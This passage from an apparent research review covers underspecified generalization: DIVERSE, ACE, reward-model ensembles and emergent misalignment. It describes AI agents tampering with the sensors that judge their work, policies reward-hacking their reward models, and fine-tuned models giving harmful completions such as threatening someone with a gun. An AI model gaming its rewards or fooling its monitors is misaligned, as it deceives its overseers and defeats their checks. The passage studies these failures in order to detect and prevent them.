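where D measures how much the variant's answers differ from the original model's, Δ is the relative increase in training loss, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.05, a variant whose loss is 5% higher keeps 61% of its score for disagreement, and one whose loss is 10% higher keeps 14%. The researchers then discard any variant that falls outside the tolerance on separate validation data.

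On CIFAR-10, the search produced 640 candidates in under nine minutes, while retraining took more than twelve and a half hours. Retraining usually gave more diverse models, though. For the two larger networks, the search found no near-optimal variants when z had 16 or more numbers, so in practice it explored only a few directions around the original model.

DIVERSE also rewards disagreement on the training data. When two rules agree on every training example, as with the cows and camels, finding the second one doesn't raise the score. The same search could measure disagreement on unlabeled target data instead, but Eerlings and colleagues didn't test this.

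They also warn that the variants may not differ in any way that people can interpret. One response is to use models that first score concepts with human names and then classify from those scores. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes five near-optimal models of this kind that all recognize beavers but rely on different mixtures of physical traits, behavior and surroundings. A person can see how these models differ as long as the difference involves one of the named concepts.

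## Concept extrapolation, from model splintering to ACE, 2020 to 2025

Most of the experiments so far used pictures, such as birds, vehicles and tumors, where somebody knows the right label. Armstrong came to the same problem by thinking about values, and in 2020 used the term "model splintering" for what happens when a system enters a new situation, or learns a better model of the world, and the concepts that define its goal no longer fit. Concept extrapolation means extending such a concept sensibly to the new situation.

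Some concepts extend easily. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong points out that a car in a new color is still a car. Energy in relativity is not quite the same as energy in Newtonian physics, but is clearly its successor. Temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold. His moral example is "all men are created equal", which led by fairly direct steps to votes for women, although the people who wrote it seem not to have intended that. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) discusses the problem of extrapolating values and argues that AI alignment requires solving it.

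Armstrong also formally defined when a reward function splinters. A reward function R scores situations by a set of features F in a model of the world. A more detailed model has a larger set of features, F*. A refactoring of R is a reward function on F* that gives the same scores as R in every situation the original model covered. R splinters if it has several natural refactorings that give different scores elsewhere.

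In a toy example from the interview, every training picture of a smiling person has "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". A reward for happy pictures could depend on the face or on the word. This makes no difference until the system learns to edit the words. It can then earn the word-based reward by writing "happy" on a picture of a miserable person.

A splintered value is therefore underspecified, and its refactorings are different ways of extending it. The example also shows that an ambiguity can stay harmless for a long time and then become dangerous when the system gains a new ability.

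People's stated preferences can leave a question open because they haven't expressed a clear preference in enough detail, in which case the system can ask them. The question may also be open because their own concept breaks down in the new situation, and Armstrong thinks that asking is not enough in that case.

The number of possible extensions can be very large. In another of Armstrong's examples, an image with one 0 above another has the label 0, and an image with one 1 above another has the label 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so hundreds of rules fit. Armstrong argues that the unlabeled data determine which features are worth separating. If many unlabeled images have a 0 above a 1, the top and bottom digits predict different labels. If the images instead join the left half of one digit to the right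 half of another, the left and right halves do. A method that relies on such data can therefore find only the ambiguities that the data contain.

Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. One reason for optimism is that the intended value may be fairly easy to find for a system with a good model of the world, which Armstrong strongly believes but has not proved. For example, real human happiness fits the footage of happy people less well than the video goal does, but much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do, so it could be the next candidate once a developer rules out the video goal.

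### Showing a person the second hypothesis

In 2022, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman turned the fable of the tank detector into an experiment. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly. The researchers then gave it unlabeled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less closely linked. In a sample of 30, most of the pictures on the "tank" side of its ranking contained no tank.

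Software from Aligned AI, the company that Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded, used the unlabeled pictures to find a second classifier that also fit the labels. The researchers then looked for the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. The first classifier labeled one picture a tank and the other a forest, and the second classifier did the opposite. A person could tell from these two pictures that the first classifier had learned brightness and the second had learned tanks. The second classifier also sorted the unlabeled pictures correctly.

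Yudkowsky had asked how a program could come up with a second idea. This one did, in a form that a person could judge at a glance, and nobody had to think of brightness in advance. However, the unlabeled pictures already included tanks in dim light, and CLIP's pretraining had probably taught it to recognize tanks. Leask and colleagues also gave no accuracy figures and didn't explain how the software found the second classifier. A reader who asked for technical details was promised a paper.

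### The coin at the right-hand end

Aligned AI's next demonstration used an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training but in a random place during the test. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are both goals that fit the training rewards perfectly, and agents usually learn to go right.

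Shah and colleagues prevented this by training an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth. The agent could then find coins anywhere in the level. As with the apples and shields, they knew which situations were missing and could provide rewards in them.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the problem without any rewards from the new levels. They used Aligned AI's method, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation):

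1. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and recorded which situations earned a reward. Each record combined two successive screens, which show the agent's movement, with a gray bar that encoded its action.
2. The agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, mostly by moving right. The researchers saved the first 50 steps of each level.
3. ACE compared these records with the training records and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
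4. A person could look at one high-scoring image for each reward function and choose the right one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.1% |
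| ACE, average of the two reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The first row shows that an agent often runs into the coin just by going right. The ordinary agent did only 3.6 percentage points better than that, perhaps because it had learned to avoid obstacles, while the best ACE agent did 16.2 points better. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. This suggests the ACE agent had learned a different goal, not just better jumping.

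The comparison leaves some doubt about the size of the effect, because the ACE agents practiced in the new levels and the ordinary agent didn't. The researchers also didn't train an agent on the true reward in those levels, so it is unclear how many of ACE's remaining failures came from the wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

The agent that averaged the two reward functions did not need a human to choose between them, which is useful when nobody is available. But averaging works less well when two extensions of a value require opposite actions. Minimax regret, another approach to the problem of agents learning wrong goals, trains an agent to limit how far it falls short of the best possible result in any level.

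Armstrong and colleagues call ACE proprietary and don't describe the algorithm, so other researchers could not have reproduced the result from their paper. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that the company had applied for a patent. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE already made good progress with half as many examples, and that the aim was for it to get the right goal at the first unfamiliar example. According to Kahn, ACE tests which goal best accounts for the new data. But the new levels gave no rewards, so nothing in them could show that the coin was the right goal, and in the published experiment a person supplied that information.

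### How ACE trains two heads

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm in full. The researchers tested it on image and text classifiers, not on CoinRun. Aligned AI partly funded the work.

In their formal problem, several concepts agree on all the source data but sometimes differ on the target data, and the aim is to train one head for each concept. This is harder than finding only the intended rule, because the shortcut must also appear as an accurate rule of its own. For two concepts C₁ and C₂ with labels 0 and 1, the mix rate is

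r = P(C₁ = 0, C₂ = 1) + P(C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0).

The developer has to supply a lower bound on r, meaning a share of conflicting inputs that the target data are likely to reach or exceed. In the cow and camel example, each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary loss of both heads on a batch of labeled source pictures.
2. For each unlabeled target picture, compute the probability that head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 answers "camel", which is p₁(cow) × p₂(camel). Do the same for the opposite pair of answers.
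3. For each pair of answers, select the k pictures with the highest probability. This is called a top-k selection. Here k is the number of target pictures times the lower bound for that type of conflict, rounded down.
4. Add a penalty of −ln(probability) for each selected picture, and no penalty for the others.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the source loss plus a multiple of the penalty.

Suppose that the heads already differ slightly and k is 1:

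| Target picture | p₁(cow) | p₂(cow) | Head 1 "cow", head 2 "camel" | Head 1 "camel", head 2 "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cow on sand | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.36** | 0.06 |
| Camel on grass | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 | **0.42** |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

ACE selects the cow on sand for one pair of answers and the camel on grass for the other. The penalties are −ln 0.36 = 1.02 and −ln 0.42 = 0.87, and the familiar pictures add nothing to them. To reduce the penalties, training pushes head 1 toward relying on the animal and head 2 toward relying on the background. In effect, ACE turns the most promising disagreements into labels and trains on them, a technique called self-training.

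The penalty also requires confident answers. If both heads give every target picture a 50% chance of being a cow, their mutual information is zero, the best possible score on that part of the DivDis objective. In ACE, each selected picture would still add −ln 0.25 = 1.39 to the penalty.

A larger example shows the difference between ACE and DivDis more clearly. Suppose there are 1,000 target pictures, including 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, for a mix rate of 10%. With a lower bound of 0.1 split evenly between the two types of conflict, ACE acts on 50 pictures of each type. DivDis favors independent heads, and two heads that each predict "cow" half the time are independent only if they disagree on about 500 pictures.

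| Method | Disagreements favored by the penalty | Pictures among these where the concepts agree |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 1,000 | 900 |
| DivDis | about 500 | about 400 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | at least 500 | at least 400 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | at least 100 | none, if the heads find the real conflicts |

The correct pair of rules has a mutual information of 0.37 here, and DivDis could get a lower value by making the heads disagree on pictures where the concepts agree.

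Early in training, the heads may differ for irrelevant reasons, and self-training can reinforce mistakes. Daniels and colleagues therefore start the lower bound at zero and raise it in equal steps with each pass through the data. This schedule made only a modest difference when the final bound was 0.1, but it helped a lot when the final bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, perhaps because the bound was then too high for only part of the training.

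### When the correct rules have the lowest penalty

Daniels and colleagues explain these differences with the theory of scoring rules. Let S(p, q) be the penalty for predictions p when the correct answers are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p, so no wrong pair of heads has a lower penalty than the correct pair. For two concepts, they prove when each method's penalty is proper:

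| Method | Proper if and only if |
|---|---|
| D-BAT | r = 1 |
| DivDis | r = P(C₁ = 0)P(C₂ = 1) + P(C₁ = 1)P(C₂ = 0) |
| ACE | The lower bound for each type of conflict is no higher than its true rate |

The first two conditions are consistent with Benoit and colleagues' finding that each method has its own best mix rate. However, the best rate for DivDis moves away from 50% when the concepts divide the data unevenly. In one version of the celebrity photographs, 92% of the people had dark hair and 80% were women, so hair color and gender would be independent only if they conflicted in about 75% of the photographs.

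The argument for ACE is that the correct pair of heads incurs the lowest possible penalty if the bound is low enough. The correct pair ranks the real conflicts first, so all the selected inputs are real conflicts. The heads give the selected answers a probability of 1, and the penalty is −ln 1 = 0. If the bound is too high, there are not enough real conflicts to fill the selection, and the correct heads incur a penalty on inputs where they rightly don't give the selected pair of answers.

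A proper penalty gives only a weak guarantee, because wrong heads can also have the lowest penalty. Ordinary training is proper in this sense too, since it ignores the target data. Training ACE with a very low bound is almost the same as ordinary training, so the bound should be as high as possible without exceeding the true mix rate.

The two types of conflict can also have very different frequencies. In the main version of the celebrity photographs, 49% of the target pictures showed women with dark hair and only 1% showed blond men. A bound of 0.1 split evenly would make ACE look for blond men in 5% of the pictures, which is too many even though the total mix rate is 50%. The researchers combined the two types in the loss for unbalanced data like these and kept them separate for balanced data. This choice significantly affected the results, so a developer needs some idea of how the conflicts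 are split between the two types as well as how common they are overall.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Earlier methods often chose training settings using labeled target data, which a developer looking for unknown ambiguities would not have. Held-out source data cannot replace those labels when the correlation is complete.

Daniels and colleagues instead use the total validation loss, which adds the loss on held-out source data to the disagreement penalty on held-out unlabeled target data. Across five data sets and three seeds, this total predicted ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it predicted accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method. Source loss alone was misleading for ACE, since models with a lower source loss tended to make more mistakes on the test.

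The total validation loss can also help set the lower bound. The loss stays about the same while the bound is below the true mix rate, because the heads can find enough real conflicts, and rises when the bound is too high. A developer can train with many bounds and pick the highest one before the loss clearly increases. This worked very well on the artificial collages and moderately well on the bird and celebrity images. However, the researchers chose the cutoff for a clear increase after seeing the true mix rates and the test results, and they haven't tested it on other data. A reliable version would be useful for learned values, since it would estimate how often two readings of the same training examples conflict in new situations.

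### Tests on images and text

The main experiments used six data sets with complete correlation: a simple grid of points, two kinds of collage, the bird images, the celebrity photos, and the MNLI sentence pairs. The researchers varied the mix rate up to 100% and compared ACE, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, against DivDis and D-BAT. They checked whether the heads had learned both concepts, not only the intended one.

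ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was valid and fairly close to the true mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT did worse at mix rates where their penalties were not proper. On the bird, celebrity and sentence datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate, even though that bound was sometimes too high. The results therefore fit the proper-scoring argument in general, but not in every case.

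The researchers also used the original Waterbirds data, with the 240 exceptions. The labels gave only the type of bird:

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

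ACE's advantage over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is within the noise, as the standard deviation for DivDis was 8.1 points. Lee and colleagues had reported a much higher figure for DivDis on these data, 81.0% without group labels, so the comparison depends partly on the training setup. The difference in background accuracy is much clearer. With a bound of 0.5, ACE produced a head that recognized the background in 90.7% of the pictures without any background labels. This may matter more than a small gain in classifying birds to someone who wants to see both interpretations of the labels.

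The lower bound of 0.1 was valid but did much worse. The two concepts conflict in about half of the target pictures, so this bound used only a fifth of the conflicts.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels. D-BAT's bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because it had a cleaner background rule to disagree with. ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%, again the best of the four.

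### Good outcomes and fooled sensors

The experiment closest to learned values is about measurement tampering. An AI agent performs a task, and several sensors report whether the outcome is good. A detector has to tell whether the agent achieved a good outcome or tampered with the sensors so that a bad one would look good.

It learns from trusted cases, in which the sensors are always accurate, so the concepts "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" are completely correlated, as with the animal and the background. The two concepts differ in some of the untrusted cases, where the agent may have tampered with the sensors. Daniels and colleagues gave ACE the untrusted cases without any labels or sensor readings. They used two benchmarks, "Diamond in a Vault" and "Generated Stories", and language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, which are very small by current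 standards.

In these data sets, the agent never tampers when the outcome is really good. The only possible conflict is therefore a bad outcome with good sensor reports, so the researchers used only the half of the ACE penalty that covers this case. They could also tell which head to choose, because wherever the heads disagree, the one that answers "bad" must be following the outcome. The method required knowing how the outcome and the sensor reports could conflict, but it didn't require labels for disputed cases.

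The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real good outcome above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing method called probing for evidence of tampering did best, with 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that method on the diamonds, and on the stories it was behind but still well ahead of two simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

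The best method learns from untrusted cases in which the sensors contradict one another, a sign that the agent fooled only some of them. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could help against an agent that never causes such contradictions, but they didn't test this. The conditions also suited ACE, because about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes and the researchers used a lower bound of 0.1.

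The untrusted cases were also generally harder than the trusted ones, so two heads could disagree because a case was difficult, not because anyone had tampered with a sensor. Daniels and colleagues see this as part of a basic limitation of ACE. Its heads, like those in DivDis, can disagree about an unrelated feature as long as they fit the source labels. They suggest adding a penalty that makes the network represent source and target data more similarly, but leave this to later work.

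The other basic limitation they name is ACE's sensitivity to the lower bound. Setting this bound takes many training runs, which would be expensive with a large model. Armstrong has continued this line of research under the name "value generalization". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a small research team with modest computing resources to develop it.

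## Reward models and language models that learn different preferences from the same data, 2023 to 2026

Most of the experiments described so far used classifiers, which learn to label inputs. Developers of language models also train models on human preferences, usually with a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developers then use these scores to train another model, called the policy, or to choose among its answers. If the same preference data can produce reward models that favor different answers, the ambiguity affects something much closer to a value than a classification rule is.

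The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ as

P = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability. Scores of 3 and 1 give 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. The data therefore never determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. This is harmless when a developer only compares answers to one prompt, since both reward models rank them in the same order. It would be more serious if reward models with the same accuracy ranked new answers differently.

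### Twenty-five reward models

To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied the 2020 seed protocol to preference learning. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch, changing only the seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. They did this at three model sizes, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

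The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for answers from a helpful assistant (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a policy generates n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16. Random picks would match 6% of the time.

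| Task and model size | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. This somewhat overstates how much their preferences differ, because several answers may be about equally good, and a tiny difference in scores then changes the choice.

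A better measure is how other reward models score the chosen answer. At the largest size, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88, as scored by the reward model that chose them. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and those from other runs gave them 2.35, which is still about three-quarters of the improvement. Noise alone would produce some gap, because picking the highest score favors answers that a model happens to overrate. But noise would not make models from the same pretraining run agree more with one another, so part of the difference comes from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same pattern in their BERT models.

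The reward models also disagreed more when the researchers trained a policy with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. Their rankings of the policy's answers became less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was small. A policy in training moves toward whatever its reward model overrates, so it tends to produce the answers on which reward models are least reliable, whereas a classifier may meet inputs unlike its training data only by accident.

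### What an ensemble can and can't fix

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in its reward model. If different reward models make different errors, combining their scores should make this harder. Eisenstein and colleagues combined scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of answers that the models disagree about. They first had to bring the models' scores to a common level, because a median is meaningless if one model's scores are around 3 and another's are around 103. To do this, they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

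Ensembles of five reward models chose better summaries than single models did, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. At the largest model size, when choosing the best of 64 summaries, a single reward model's choice beat the policy's ordinary output 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models from the same pretraining run and 90.0% for five from different runs. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which could share their errors. A separate language model not trained on the preference data also rated the ensembles above single models, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first judge did.

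Ensembles did not remove the errors that all the members shared. The researchers found five, including these:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After training with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.
- Summaries became twice as long, and the passages they copied from the original post also doubled in length.
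- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The reward models' preferences for lists and for long summaries may have different causes. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so the preference for length came partly from the data and was exaggerated by training, which makes it partly a structural failure. The data showed no similar preference for lists, so that one probably came from an inductive bias that all the reward models shared.

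Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. This resembles the failure of all 100 BERT models on passive sentences. The reward models differed only in their seeds, and nobody trained them to disagree, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model unaffected by lists would have been hard to find.

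Another approach is to specify the reward more fully. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a reward is underspecified, which behavior gets rewarded depends on what the training data happen to show and on the policy's inductive bias. It describes recent work that scores each answer against a rubric, a list of desirable properties, and combines the scores. A rubric could easily include the length of a summary, but few people would have thought to include the number of lists before they saw the problem.

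### Where the differences come from

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much ten reward models differ on individual answers. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on a mixture of public preference data. They then froze it, attached nine more output heads, and trained all ten heads separately on the same data. The average variance of the ten scores for an answer was above 4 on each of four test sets, a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. The difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially between heads. An overall shift in a head's scores would cancel out of that difference, so the heads disagreed about how much better one answer was than another.

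The ten heads shared one frozen model, and each had only 2,048 weights to adjust, so ten fully separate reward models would probably differ more. The variance also doesn't measure how often two heads rank a pair of answers differently, which matters more for finding out what the models prefer.

The researchers used the variance to make training more cautious. Under their objective, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

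π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂ / (βσ²)),

where π₀ is the original policy, r̂ is the average score, σ² is the variance and β sets how cautious the training is. Take β = 1. An answer with a score of 4 and a variance of 4 has its original probability multiplied by e, or 2.7. An answer with a score of 3 and a variance of 1 has it multiplied by e³, or 20, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. So the answer that the heads agree on gains more, despite its lower score.

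The researchers trained 80 policies with each method, starting from the small language model GPT-2. The estimated risk of ending up worse than the original policy was 29% with ordinary training and 5% with the cautious version, and average quality was about the same. The cautious version is useful protection against disagreement between reward models, but it can't help with an error they all share, such as the bias toward lists, because a shared error causes little variance in their scores.

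Pretraining also affects the reward models that developers use. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. When the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while the one based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest.

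The pattern held across 54 versions of such questions. Reward models based on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the difference reversed, as expected if it reflects the models' preferences. The effect was medium-sized. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained. They also trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, and the difference persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data.

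Preference data consist mostly of full answers to practical requests, so they probably contain little information about whether love is greater than freedom. The reward models had to generalize to a question the data barely covered, and the way they generalized reflected their pretraining. One-word answers are an extreme case, though, and the bias may be weaker for ordinary answers. For those, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models score text written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they were trained on.

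### Two tables that share 55% of their entries

It is often unclear which rules fit human preferences equally well. A 2025 experiment with small networks avoided this problem by using two rules that researchers could write out in full.

The researchers built two tables, each with a row and a column for each of the same 120 symbols. As in a multiplication table, each cell contains the result of combining its row's symbol with its column's. Each table follows a strict pattern, so a network that discovers the pattern can fill in cells it has never seen. The two tables have the same entry in 7,920 of the 14,400 cells, or 55%, and different entries in the rest. The researchers trained networks only on the matching cells, so the training data fit both tables perfectly.

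| Tables | Networks trained | Learned one table | Learned the other | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 symbols | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
| 24 symbols | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

The networks in each row differed only in their initial weights. The difference between 4% and 6% is too small to mean much with 100 networks. In the larger experiment, one table was 13 times as common as the other. A researcher who trained 100 of those networks would have a 61% chance of never seeing the rarer table, and would need to train about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

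The researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the shared cells. The networks always got the other shared cells right and disagreed only on cells where the tables differed, so testing on held-out data did not reveal the disagreement.

The large share of networks that learned neither table complicates the idea of two competing hypotheses. Their answers on the remaining cells varied and were generally not simply a mixture of the two tables. Someone who had never seen either table could extend the data in a great many ways, most of them with no obvious description. Training a network on an ambiguous value might likewise produce extensions that are neither the intended value nor a recognizable alternative.

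Networks that learned the more common of the smaller tables tended to have lower training loss, smaller weights and a lower score on a measure of complexity. With a third pair of tables, the networks only ever learned the one in which the order of the two symbols doesn't matter. Both results suggest a preference for simplicity, but the researchers found no measure of the tables themselves that always predicted which one networks would learn.

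About 7% of networks that had fully learned one of the 120-symbol tables lost part of it when they were trained further on the shared cells alone, though they still got every shared cell right. A few later recovered the lost part. Further training can therefore make a model lose the intended extension without changing its accuracy on the training data.

The variation also depends on the architecture. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, the training data fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. For example, a model could accept a string of brackets because it has as many opening as closing brackets, or because the brackets are properly nested. LSTMs, an older type of network, always learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type behind current language models, learned different rules depending on their random seeds and training settings.

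Other work with bracket strings suggests that a model's internals can help predict which rule it will apply to unfamiliar strings. Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input a transformer combines. Transformers whose attention followed the nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones too, even when they didn't rely on those attention patterns to get their answers.

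### Insecure code and harmful advice

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Their examples fit at least two rules. A model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same, or learn to be harmful in general, which would also change its answers to questions unrelated to code.

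In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how consistently models learn the broad rule. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They also trained a twin of each on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself, and repeated everything with a second seed. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its twin trained on insecure code wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

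The table shows how much worse the insecure model scored than its twin. An asterisk means the difference was statistically significant.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

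The other seven models showed no significant effect on either seed. GPT-4o, which the researchers also tested, became misaligned again.

Only two of the 12 open models were misaligned on both seeds. The three mixed cases are weak evidence that the seed decides which rule a model learns, because the first seed also made all three models worse, though not significantly. Two seeds are also too few to show how much results vary between seeds. The differences between models are clearer than the differences between seeds, and larger models were more affected (a correlation of 0.67).

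The researchers tested the models at intervals during training. Broad misalignment usually appeared after a model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, they found an earlier version with at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 steps on both seeds. These models can therefore learn the narrow rule, at least approximately, and ordinary training comes close to it before broad misalignment develops.

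Some of those earlier versions may have been less safe than they looked. Under prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. The early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a much more consistent effect. All 12 models became significantly misaligned, and stopping training early never both prevented this and kept 90% of what the model had learned. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the test sentences include questions about safety and harm, which are close to medical advice. Only 7 of the 12 models did worse on truthfulness.

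Accidental features of the training data can also mislead researchers who study generalization. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first stage, as expected. In the second stage, about 40 safe examples reversed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the third. Safe training seemed to have a strong and lasting effect.

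But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. Safe advice had been correlated with longer answers in the training data, like the animal and the background in the cow example. Experiments on how models extend a value can therefore have the same ambiguity as the data they study.

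### Looking for a narrower solution

If ordinary training can end in either a narrow or a broad solution, changing the details of training should sometimes produce the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by varying the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much the weights change at each stage of training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behavior on other questions than the other.

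The largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100, on a set of 24 questions. It shrank with more questions, to between 1.5 and 4.1 points on the largest sets, so the first figure was mostly noise from a small test. Runs that fit the risky advice better generally behaved worse elsewhere, regardless of the schedule.

This is fairly good evidence that the schedule doesn't matter much for this model and data. It is weaker evidence about whether a narrow solution exists. The researchers note that all the runs may have ended in the same solution, or in different ones with the same broad effect. They also didn't reward any run for behaving differently from the others, which DivDis or D-BAT would do.

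*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues got a model to learn a narrow solution by penalizing changes from its original behavior. The broad solution reached a lower loss for weight changes of the same size and was less sensitive to small disturbances, which would explain why ordinary training tends to produce it. As with BERT and the passive sentences, researchers had to change the training to get the other solution.

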